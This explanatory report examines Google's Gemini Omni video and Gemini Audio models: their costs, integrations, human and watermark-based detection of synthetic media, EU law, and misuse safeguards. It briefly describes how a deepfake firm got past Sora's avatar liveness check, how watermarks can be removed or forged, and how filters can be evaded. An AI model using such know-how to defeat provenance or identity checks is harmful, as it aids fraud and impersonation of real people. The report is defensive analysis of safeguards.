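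Edits cost as much as new clips because Omni returns a whole new video each time. A 10-second clip at 720p with three edits, like the series in the violinist demonstration, costs about $2.78. Google also charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million text output tokens, which include the model's reasoning, but these charges are minor. Filling the entire input limit of 131,072 tokens would add about 20 cents, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning add less than a cent.

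Developers get few discounts. According to TrustList, 1.2 has no free tier. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) reports that 1.1 had no free tier either, and no discount for batch jobs, which are requests that can wait. Google does discount batch jobs on its text-only Flash models. The price of 1.1 was the same in the Gemini API and on Google's enterprise platform, so developers couldn't save by switching. Those still using 1.1 should pay less once Google reroutes their requests to 1.2, because it charges the 1.2 price for rerouted requests.

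Checking an educational video can cost far more than generating it. K-Dense rated 16 of its 34 Omni clips as accurate. At that rate, a developer would need about 2.1 attempts to get one accurate clip, which would cost $2.22 for 15 seconds at 720p. If an expert paid $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, checking adds about $10.60 per accurate clip. A further price cut from Google would barely change the total, but a more accurate model would lower it substantially.

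### Is Omni cheap compared with its rivals?

Advertised prices make it hard to compare Omni with its rivals, because sellers often quote their cheapest setting. Atlas Cloud offers MiniMax H3, a Chinese rival, "From $0.02 per Second", with a 60% discount and no stated resolution. At that rate, 15 seconds would cost $0.30, less than an Omni draft. If the rate already includes the discount, the normal price would be $0.05 a second, or $0.75 for 15 seconds. That would still be below Omni's 720p price, but it could be for a lower resolution.

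The number of attempts can affect the cost of a usable clip as much as the price per attempt. The creator Alpha Mom needed seven attempts to generate a bridge jump with the first Omni Flash and four with Seedance 2.0. Seedance would have been cheaper for that scene if its price per clip were less than 1.75 times Omni's. One creator's results with one prompt are weak evidence about other scenes, and Omni 1.2 may need fewer attempts. A studio can run the same test on a few of its own prompts for under $50.

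### What a voice call costs

Google charges separately for the audio a live model hears and the audio it produces. These are its prices for two of the models:

| Model | Audio input, per million tokens | Audio output, per million tokens | Input, per minute | Output, per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.1 Flash Live (March) | $3.00 | $12.00 | $0.005 | $0.018 |
| 3.5 Live Translate (August) | $3.50 | $21.00 | $0.0053 | $0.0315 |

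The prices of 3.8 Live, Transcribe and the speech generators may be quite different, so developers may want to check Google's current price page before budgeting. The faster Gemini 4 Live costs the same as 3.8 Live, according to TestingCatalog.

Suppose a patient's call to the dental clinic lasts ten minutes, the app sends audio throughout, and the model talks for four of those minutes. Google's per-minute prices correspond to 25 tokens a second, or 1,500 a minute. At the 3.1 Flash Live rates that Google listed in March, the call costs:

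Input: 10 × 1,500 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.045

Output: 4 × 1,500 × $12 / 1,000,000 = $0.072

The total is about 12 cents. Google also charges for thinking tokens as part of the output price. Twenty replies with 500 thinking tokens each would add 4.5 cents if Google bills those tokens at the text rate of $4.50 per million. Streaming from a camera for the whole call would add about 2 cents. The clinic also has to pay for the phone line.

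This calculation counts each second of audio once. Some voice services charge for the whole conversation so far at every turn. If the history builds up evenly to ten minutes of audio over 20 turns, that method would bill the clinic for 157,500 input tokens instead of 15,000, raising the input cost from 4.5 cents to 47 cents. The clinic's developer can find out which method applies by making one long test call and checking the bill.

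Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of staff. Extended Thinking failed about a third of the tasks on τ-Voice, the customer service test. If a third of the clinic's callers needed ten minutes with a receptionist paid $20 an hour, staff time would cost an average of $1.11 per call, more than nine times the model's 12 cents. The clinic would therefore save more with a model that completes more calls than with one that costs half as much per minute.

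Live Translate costs about 3.7 cents a minute when the translation lasts as long as the original speech. Google also offers developers a free tier, but uses data from it to improve its products. It doesn't use paid-tier data this way, so the paid tier is the better choice for a conversation between a doctor and a patient.

Access to some audio features depends on a project's usage tier in the Gemini API as well as on price. With Gemini 4 Live, only Tier 3 projects can copy a particular person's voice. Other developers can choose from more than 2,000 ready-made voices.

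### Who has built products with them?

Several large companies offer Omni to their customers. Adobe put it into Firefly, its set of AI tools for making images and video. Figma, which makes design software, has it in Weave, a tool for building media step by step on a canvas. Although Runway develops its own video models, it also offers Omni. The advertising group WPP added it to WPP Open, its marketing platform.

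These integrations exist, but the accompanying praise is weak evidence because Google chose the quotations for its own announcements. In Nangia and Fortin's post, Figma's creative director calls Omni "one of the strongest video models available in Figma Weave". The same director's quotation in Gerstenhaber's June post is about the image generator Nano Banana 2 Lite, not Omni. WPP wrote that its teams had "tested" product swaps and style changes for clients, but did not say that those clients had run the resulting ads.

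Two endorsements cited by Google look less convincing beside outside tests. GMI Cloud, which sells access to AI models, praised Omni's accuracy in educational videos, saying "the details hold up under scrutiny", but K-Dense found serious errors in 14 of its 34 clips. In Gerstenhaber's post, a creative director at invideo was surprised by how well Omni handled visual effects, but invideo's own review found frequent errors in complicated motion. Both of invideo's statements could be true, since an effect can look impressive and still break the laws of physics.

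Evidence from outside Google's announcements mainly shows that companies think they can sell Omni. Pika, known for its own video generator, lists *Gemini Omni Flash Text To Video* in its business catalogue. Vercel, Runware, Atlas Cloud, Pletor and Artlist also sell access. But a listing costs a reseller little and doesn't show how many people use the model. Artlist's decision in August to make customers choose a role for each reference is slightly better evidence of use, because it suggests that enough of them were using Omni to run into problems.

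Less is known about who uses the audio models. Google is probably the largest user of its live models, through its own products. Outside Google, the best-documented uses are trials, such as Grab's test of Live Translate. TestingCatalog reports that Aira, a service that connects blind and low-vision people with human visual interpreters, is also trying a prototype built on Gemini 4 Live. The prototype uses a preview feature that lets the model monitor a camera feed and speak when the scene changes. Aira is running it alongside its interpreters, who can step in if the model makes a mistake.

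## How can a viewer or listener tell that a clip is synthetic?

Looking and listening are unreliable ways to identify synthetic clips. In recent studies, people correctly told real videos from generated ones about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and could barely tell cloned voices from real ones. Software that checks for a hidden watermark or a signed record does much better, but only on clips that carry one.

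### How well do people do without help?

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 test in which 973 US adults each watched 18 silent videos of everyday scenes. Nine were real, and the other nine came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, people correctly identified 62.5% of the videos as real or generated, or about 11 of the 18, with individual scores from 4 to 18. The researchers had picked generated clips that looked realistic, so the test was probably harder than one using a random sample of AI videos.

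Participants predicted their own average score almost exactly, but they overestimated their rank relative to others by about 13 percentile points. Those who were too sure of their answers were also more willing to share the videos and more likely to call them human-made. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who spread fake videos may see no reason to check them.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips and compared three ways of making a video.

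| Type of clip | Model | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real footage | – | 64% |
| A still picture set in motion | LTX Video | 79% |
| Real footage extended beyond its frame | Wan VACE | 49% |
| Video from a written prompt | Veo 3 | 43% |

Viewers took the Veo 3 clips for real 57% of the time, compared with 64% for real footage. But the study included only six Veo clips. Each method also used a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Viewers also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards suspecting AI, but their averages imply that viewers answered "AI" for only about 47% of clips.

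*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) is a much larger study, with nearly 18,000 videos and three reviewers for each. Reviewers could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss. They recognised 60.3% of generated videos and 71.9% of real ones, with large differences between generators.

Omni's clips may be harder to recognise as synthetic than Veo 3's, since Arena's voters clearly preferred Omni to Veo 3.1, the successor to Veo 3. But Omni's clips also have sound, which the two smaller studies left out, and a badly synchronised voice could reveal a fake.

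Cloned voices are at least as hard to detect. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) used an ElevenLabs tool to clone 40 people's voices from about four minutes of speech each. Fifty listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 listeners heard AI voices that didn't imitate a specific person, and called those human 41% of the time and real voices 81%. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues. They ran the tests in October 2024, so newer voices may be more convincing.

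In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners also judged a real recording and a clone of the same person's voice to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. A caller who sounds like a relative or a patient may therefore be someone else.

### How SynthID marks a file

SynthID is Google's imperceptible watermark for AI-generated media. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public account, describes the version for still images, which uses two neural networks. An encoder very slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and a detector scores how likely any image is to contain those changes.

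Google trains the detector on marked and unmarked images. Before the detector sees an image, software alters it the way ordinary use might, for example by compressing it, cropping it or adding a colour filter. Training then tries to minimise the detector's errors:

average of [ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, f(x) is the marked image, τ is a random alteration and g is the detector's output, which should be +1 for a marked image and −1 for an unmarked one. The penalty ℓ grows when the output is wrong. The second part limits d, the visible difference between the original and marked images, to a small amount ε. A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect after editing, but people might notice it.

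Google adds its watermark after generation so that one system works for all its generators, though the encoder can mark the first part of a video or audio clip while the model is still producing the rest. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the mark is in the pixels of a video and the frequencies of a sound recording. Some other systems add a watermark during generation by steering the model's random choices, which can preserve picture quality but ties the detector to a particular model.

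A watermark can also carry a short hidden message. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512 × 512 pixel image. A service could use some of those bits to identify the company whose AI made the image.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marks after alterations of random strength and 99.72% at the harshest settings, where the best competing system detected 83.37%. Its lowest rate was 98.06%, for combinations of several harsh alterations. Google ran the test itself and used still images. A video that has passed through several apps may lose more of its signal.

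*Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI image detectors, cites security audits that found invisible watermarks, including SynthID, to be more fragile than their developers suggest. Google's researchers accept that perfect security is impossible, and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. An attacker might try to remove the watermark from a fake, or forge one on genuine footage so that, for example, a real video of a crime looks AI-generated.

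### How often is a detector wrong?

A detector can flag a file that has no mark (a false positive) or miss a mark that is there (a false negative). A stricter score threshold reduces false positives but causes more false negatives.

To choose a threshold, Gowal and colleagues compare each new image with a set of images that they know to be unmarked:

p = (1 + unmarked images that score at least as high) / (1 + all unmarked images in the set)

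Suppose the set has 9,999 images and 4 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 5 / 10,000, or 0.0005. If the detector flags an image only when p is at most 0.001, it should wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of unmarked images. It can also run a similar comparison with marked images and return no result when the evidence is unclear.

Even a 0.1% rate can produce many false alarms, because it applies to every unmarked file and there may be a lot of them. This table shows what would happen to a million clips if the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked clips and found 99.72% of marked ones, as in Google's harshest image test.

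| Marked clips per million | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 99,720 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,972 | 990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 997 | 999 | 50% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. When marked clips are rare, a large share of the flags are wrong because the detector checks so many unmarked clips. A platform that automatically removed every flagged video could delete hundreds of genuine ones.

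The researchers chose the 0.1% rate to compare systems, and Google's public detector may do much better. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the detector's documents, which describe false alarms as very rare. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that Google's checking tools handle more than a million requests a day. If most of those files were unmarked, even one false alarm per 100,000 would mean up to ten a day.

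### C2PA Content Credentials

Content Credentials are a signed record attached to a media file. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A record can show which tool made a clip, when, and what someone later did to it.

To create the record, software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the record and the hash with the company's secret key. Anyone with compatible software can use the matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. If someone trims an Omni clip in a compatible editing program, the program can add a second signed entry.

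A valid signature proves who signed the file, but it doesn't prove that the events shown happened. A camera could sign footage of a staged accident, and the record would correctly show that the footage came from a camera.

The main weakness is that the record is stored in the file's metadata, separate from the picture and sound. Many apps drop metadata when they process an upload, and a screenshot or a recording of the screen doesn't copy it. Gowal and colleagues note that people often lose metadata by accident and anyone can easily delete it on purpose.

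SynthID and Content Credentials are useful together because they fail in different ways. If someone forwards an Omni clip through an app that drops metadata, the credential disappears, but the SynthID watermark may survive. An intact credential can give details that the watermark can't, such as whether someone generated the whole clip or only replaced a sign in the background.

Google has explored a third method, fingerprinting, in which it stores a short numerical summary of each image it generates and compares new files with the stored summaries. Errors tend to be false matches rather than misses, and the number of false matches grows with the collection. Fingerprinting could still help expose forged watermarks, since a genuine Google image should have both the watermark and a matching summary.

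### Which Omni and Audio outputs carry a mark?

Omni clips from the main consumer products have both marks. The position is less clear for developers and for speech.

| Output | SynthID | Content Credentials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omni clips made or edited in the Gemini app, Flow or YouTube | Yes | Yes |
| Omni clips made through an API | Probably | Not specified |
| Speech from the Gemini Audio models | Not specified for each model | Not specified |

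The first row comes from Google DeepMind's Omni page, which names those three products but not the APIs or Google Vids. The May model card lists SynthID as a safeguard for the whole model, so API clips probably carry it too. The card doesn't mention Content Credentials.

Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* describes a tool that checks sound clips, but it doesn't list the Gemini Audio models, so it doesn't show whether live replies, translations and text-to-speech all carry the watermark. A developer can find out by generating a sample with each model and running it through the detector. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe produces text, so an audio watermark can't apply to its transcripts.

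### Where can people check a file?

Anyone can upload a clip to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made or changed it. Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced this feature for images on 20 November 2025 in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, and Google added video the next month. Search and Chrome can now check for SynthID too. Gemini also reads Content Credentials, according to the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters.

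Google also has a website, SynthID Detector, which it first opened to selected journalists and researchers in 2025. Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* on 7 October that it was open to everyone. It is free, but users have to sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. It accepts common image, video and audio files, though Google sets daily limits and bans bulk checks by software. Google deletes uploads after checking them but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours.

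The website checks only for SynthID, which OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use. Google says Apple will join them soon. For video and audio, it shows which segments carry the mark, which helps when someone has inserted ten generated seconds into an hour of real footage.

A positive result doesn't show how much of a clip is synthetic. Google's sample result describes a clip as "made or edited with Google AI", so a real interview with an AI-generated background could get the same label as a completely invented one. The viewer has to find out what changed, perhaps from a Content Credential or an earlier copy of the clip.

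OpenAI has a page that checks images and audio for SynthID and Content Credentials, but according to the EBU it doesn't accept video. Google's detector is therefore the better place to start with a video of unknown origin.

Most people won't upload every video they see to a checking website, so they depend on platforms to look for marks and add labels. Gowal and colleagues mention that Meta has announced it will follow the C2PA standard and display this information to users on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The announcement doesn't show how often the labels appear or whether viewers notice them. According to Constantin, Reuters found in July that Meta's separate checking tool missed some of the company's own AI images after a simple edit. That tool doesn't test for SynthID, but a platform that relied on a similar check would leave some fakes unlabeled.

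### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A clip with no detectable mark may be real. It may also come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, have been made before the company adopted SynthID, or have lost its mark through editing and compression. Content Credentials are even easier to lose, and many real videos never had any.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, of which 200 are AI-generated. Half of those 200 come from tools that use SynthID, and the detector finds the watermark in 95 of those 100. Of the 905 clips it doesn't flag, 105 are AI-generated. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a clip is AI-generated from 20% to about 12%, which is far from proof that the clip is real.

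It helps even less against someone trying to deceive the newsroom, who can choose a generator that adds no mark. Google recommends gathering more than one piece of evidence before deciding. For a news video, this could mean finding the person who filmed it, looking for other footage of the same event and comparing the buildings and weather with independent records. For a suspicious phone call, the safest response is to hang up and call back on a number already known to be correct.

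### What does the law require?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in a machine-readable form, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The requirement is in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Cobalt, a law firm, notes that a July regulation postponed other parts of the Act but left this date in place. Separate rules cover the labelling of deepfakes.

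Article 50 also requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. A dental clinic in Lyon whose phone agent ran on Gemini 3.8 Live would have to tell callers that the agent is an AI, since they could easily mistake its natural-sounding voice for a receptionist's.

Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The original Omni Flash came out in May and 1.2 Flash in November, so they may have had different deadlines, but both have now passed. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

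National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing the rules, and Ropes & Gray warns that they may interpret them differently. The EU's AI Office can step in when one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, which could apply to Google if regulators count Omni as a general-purpose model. The European Commission has published guidelines and a code of practice with practical steps for marking and labelling. The code is voluntary, as Addleshaw Goddard (2026) points out, but the duties in Article 50 are mandatory.

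Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, as well as hidden labels in the metadata. A 2024 California law requires large AI providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Legislators later moved the law's starting date to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply in Europe.

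## What misuse did Google test for, and what did it hold back?

Google tested Omni for deliberate misuse and for harmful results from innocent requests, but its May model card gives no scores for either. At launch, Google held back Omni's ability to change what people say in an existing video. Version 1.1 kept that restriction, and there is no sign that 1.2 lifted it.

### What people have done with fakes

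The main dangers are impersonation, fraud, sexual imagery made without consent and political deception, and they often overlap. In February 2025, fraudsters used a clone of Italian defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice to phone Italian business leaders and ask for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of Inter Milan football club, sent almost €1 million, which the police later froze.

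In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, which she went on to win. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to turn photos of real women, and some children, into sexualised images. X restricted the feature in January after governments objected.

All three cases happened before Google released Omni or any of its 2026 audio models, so none of those models was involved. The cases don't show whether anyone has misused the models since.

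A closer comparison is TIME magazine's June 2025 test of Veo 3, Google's earlier video model. TIME used it to make realistic clips of a crowd burning a Hindu temple and an election worker shredding ballots. Google replied that it had clear policies to protect users from harm, and said it would add a visible watermark to Veo 3's videos.

### Filters and red teaming

Google's safeguards for Omni began with filtering the training data for safety. Google DeepMind also counts "diverse synthetic captioning" as a safety measure. These software-written captions are meant to help the model represent many concepts accurately. They could reduce unintended failures, such as showing every surgeon as a man, but would do little to prevent deliberate misuse such as fraud.

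Filters check both the prompt and the finished video, according to Google's developer guide. The second check matters because a harmless-sounding prompt can produce a harmful video. If each filter missed 10% of banned requests, 1% would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated, and 10% would if both missed the same requests. Google doesn't give the real rates in the guide, and the filters vary by region.

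Political deception is especially hard to filter. A clip of someone shredding ballots could be a scene from a thriller, and it becomes deceptive only when someone posts it as news. A filter that checks only the prompt and the video can't detect a caption the user adds later.

The guide also bars developers from uploading and editing images of "certain recognizable people". This presumably protects politicians and celebrities better than a classmate or a former partner, whose face wouldn't be on any list. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, developers can't upload and edit images of minors. Elsewhere, children in uploaded photos depend more on the filters for protection.

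Before release, Google tried to break these defences through red teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Specialists from outside the development team attacked by hand, and software ran attacks at a larger scale. Software can try thousands of variations on a trick that almost worked, though people are better at inventing new ones.

Google's use policy covers some of what the filters miss. It bans sexually explicit, violent and hateful uses, as well as misinformation and misrepresentation. Google can cite the policy to close a user's account, but the policy doesn't prevent that user from making the first prohibited clip.

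### How does the avatar check work?

An avatar is a digital double that lets people appear in Omni videos with their own face and voice. To make one in the Gemini app, users record themselves on a phone. Sharma (2026), in *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*, describes moving the head slowly from side to side and reading random numbers aloud. Nicole Brichtova, a product director at Google DeepMind, said users must speak the numbers before Google creates and stores an avatar, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026).

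The numbers are meant to stop people from using old footage of someone else. If the app asked for six random digits, an existing recording would have a one-in-a-million chance of matching. But a voice-cloning tool can generate the digits in any order. The head movements make it harder to use a still photo, though software can animate one.

OpenAI's video app Sora used a similar check in 2025. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, reported that it got past the check within 24 hours. The company had a commercial reason to publicise this, and Google's check may be stronger, but the result shows that reading numbers aloud isn't proof of identity.

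Google's help page *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* limits avatars to adults with a personal Google account and tells the account owner to make the recording. It doesn't list an identity document among the requirements. Avatars work only in English and aren't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The video tool Google Vids added personal avatars in July. Users upload one selfie and a short voice recording, and Google restricts the avatars to the account holder's likeness, according to Bonggolto (2026) in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*. An uploaded selfie would be weaker evidence of consent than a live recording, because anyone can copy a photo from social media.

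### Consent after sharing

By late October, users could also share their avatars. *Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes friends tagging one another in prompts to make group images and videos. The recipient must accept the avatar before using it, and the owner can set an end date or withdraw access.

The recording check is meant to show that Dave agreed to have an avatar, but once he shares it, a friend can write a scene for Dave's face and voice. Google describes no step in which Dave approves each video. If he withdraws access, his friend can't make new videos but keeps the old ones. Deleting the avatar removes Dave's recordings from Google's systems, but not the videos people have already made and published.

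Sharing is safest with people who would ask before posting. An end date limits how long someone can make new clips, but it can't undo a bad clip they have already made.

Google also uses the word "avatar" for a different feature, the moving figures that businesses can add to Gemini 3.8 Live for customer service. Dent (2026) calls these figures creepy in the headline of *Google adds creepy avatars to Gemini 3.8 live's agents*. That is a fair warning about how customers may react, but it isn't evidence of misuse.

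### Why did Google withhold speech editing?

In May, Google DeepMind disclosed that Omni could change people's speech when editing a video, and said it was restricting this ability "for now". Google wrote in its launch post that it was still testing the feature and working out how to release it responsibly.

Speech editing is dangerous because most of the resulting video is real. Suppose a minister says "We will not close the hospital" in a filmed interview, and someone removes the word "not". The minister, the room and the interviewer are real, and other recordings would confirm that the interview took place, so a viewer who checked those details could become more confident in the fake.

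The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) reported that Google had released avatars but withheld speech editing, and had given no timeline for releasing it. The article's full headline describes "avatar mode" as held back, which its text contradicts.

The restriction still applied to developers using 1.1 in late October, when Google's guide listed voice editing as "not supported". Google has most likely kept it in 1.2, though the evidence is less direct. Nangia's summary covers longer clips, consistency and price. Oberoi also mentions "more natural speech", but that phrase describes how well characters speak in Omni's videos and doesn't suggest that users can rewrite a real person's words.

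But Omni can still make people appear to say things they never said. This table shows where Google drew the line.

| What the user wants | Allowed? |
| --- | --- |
| An invented character speaks in a new clip | Yes |
| The user's own avatar speaks | Yes, after the recording check |
| A friend's avatar speaks | Yes, if the friend has shared it |
| A new character replaces the speaker in the user's video | Yes, with limits on recognisable people |
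| Someone in an uploaded video says an extra line | No |
| Someone in an uploaded video says different words | No |

The risk in the fourth row is the least obvious. Google DeepMind advertises that a user can supply a video and a picture of a character, and the character will match the user's "motion and dialogue". This is useful for turning yourself into a cartoon character. But if the picture shows a real person whom the filters don't recognise, the same feature could make that person appear to say things they never said, though not necessarily in their own voice.

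Google's restriction makes one convincing kind of fake harder to produce with Omni, but it can't keep such fakes off the internet, because a fraudster could add a cloned voice with another company's tool.

### Voice cloning in Gemini Audio

Google is less restrictive about voices in Gemini Audio than in Omni. The 3.8 speech generators can copy a real person's voice with that person's consent, and Google offers voice copying in Gemini 4 Live only to developers in its third usage tier.

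A consent rule protects the person whose voice would be copied, but its strength depends on how Google checks consent. A tick box would stop almost nobody, while a live recording of a new sentence would take some effort to fake. A tier limit reduces the number of developers who can copy voices and may make them easier to trace, but an established customer can still copy a voice without permission if nobody checks for consent.

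Developers can also create a voice from a written description. This requires no recording, so there is no one to ask for consent. Someone could keep adjusting the description until the voice resembled a particular politician's. It would probably be less accurate than a clone, but might be good enough for a short call over a poor connection.

Google DeepMind's March card for 3.1 Flash Live lists six kinds of content that Google's safety policies aim to prevent: child sexual abuse material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include impersonation or fraud. This matters because the words in a scam call can be harmless. "Hi, it's me, can you call me back on this number?" would pass any filter that looked only for hateful or sexual content.

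### What do the model cards prove?

Omni's May model card lists automated and human evaluations during development, human and automated red teaming, and a review before release. It doesn't show how well the model did, because it omits the number of attacks, the share that succeeded, and the score a model needs for release.

Without those numbers, the card's description fits very different results. If testers tried 300 attacks and none worked, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. If they tried 30,000 and none worked, the upper limit would be about 0.01%.

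Google has published more for some of its general-purpose models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives automated safety results as changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro. These changes don't show how often the model gives harmful answers, because a two-point improvement could mean a fall from 3% to 1% or from 40% to 38%.

Google DeepMind's card for the general-purpose Gemini 3.8 Flash reports its human red teaming results in words rather than numbers. According to the card, the model met the child safety thresholds that Google requires before a launch, and testers found "no egregious concerns" outside the strict policies. This is still vague, but it at least discloses that there was a required standard and that the model met it.

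The May card can't show how safe later versions of Omni are. Google DeepMind has since updated it and issued a separate card for 1.2. Version 1.2 needs its own tests because longer clips and more natural speech could make a fake more convincing. On 25 November, Google DeepMind's Omni page still listed the same four types of test, without results.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge because it had published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models. Omni's first card came out in the same month as the model, so the complaint about lateness doesn't apply to it. The lack of results is a separate problem, and Google's reply about outside testers doesn't resolve it for Omni because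 the May card names none.

### Do tests of other models cover the audio models?

Google also checks its models for much larger dangers under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework uses Critical Capability Levels, thresholds above which a model could raise the risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. To set a threshold, Google works out how a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* lists risk areas including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation.

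For the 3.5 audio models, Google relied on tests of two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. According to Google DeepMind's August card, these were its most generally capable models at the time, and neither reached a threshold. Google also writes in the card that the audio models have no "meaningful new" abilities relevant to the thresholds and no material increase in performance, and concludes that they are unlikely to reach a critical level.

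For any one dangerous ability, the argument works if

A ≤ R + d < T

where A is the audio model's level, R is the tested model's level, d is the largest plausible advantage of the audio model, and T is the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 and the tested model scores 50. An advantage of 5 points for the audio model would be harmless. If the tested model scored 68, the same advantage would take the audio model over the line. The August card doesn't say how close the tested models came.

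The argument is convincing for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, because a transcription model based on older technology is unlikely to be better at designing a weapon than the two models Google tested. Google built the 3.5 audio models on Gemini 3 Pro, which is older than both. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) also describes improvements to 3.7 Flash's core reasoning.

It is weaker for harmful manipulation, because a voice can persuade people in ways that text can't, for example by sounding frightened, warm or like someone in authority. This matters little for Transcribe, which only writes text, and somewhat more for Live Translate, which repeats what another person said. It matters most for the conversation models, which choose their own words.

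In March, Google argued more simply that 3.1 Flash Live was unlikely to reach a threshold because it was "less capable" than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a model that is less capable overall can still be better at one thing, such as gaining a caller's trust. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card*, an earlier version of the August card, also relied on tests of 3.1 Pro. The August wording is better because it addresses new abilities directly, but the card doesn't describe the assessments behind it.

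A model could stay well below every critical level and still be very useful for everyday fraud. The call that cost Moratti almost €1 million needed a convincing voice and a plausible story, but no expertise in weapons or hacking.

The August conclusion doesn't automatically apply to the 3.8 audio models. Google DeepMind covers all four, two Live models and two speech generators, in one card dated 24 September. The speech generators recite a script, so a person has to supply any manipulation, while 3.8 Live Extended Thinking can reason about what a caller has said and adapt its reply.

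For the general-purpose 3.8 Flash, Google again relied on tests of 3.7 Flash. If it did the same for Extended Thinking, the argument would have the same weakness, because 3.7 Flash's results wouldn't show how a voice affects persuasion. A direct test would have some volunteers talk to Extended Thinking and others read its replies as text, then compare how often people in each group changed their minds.
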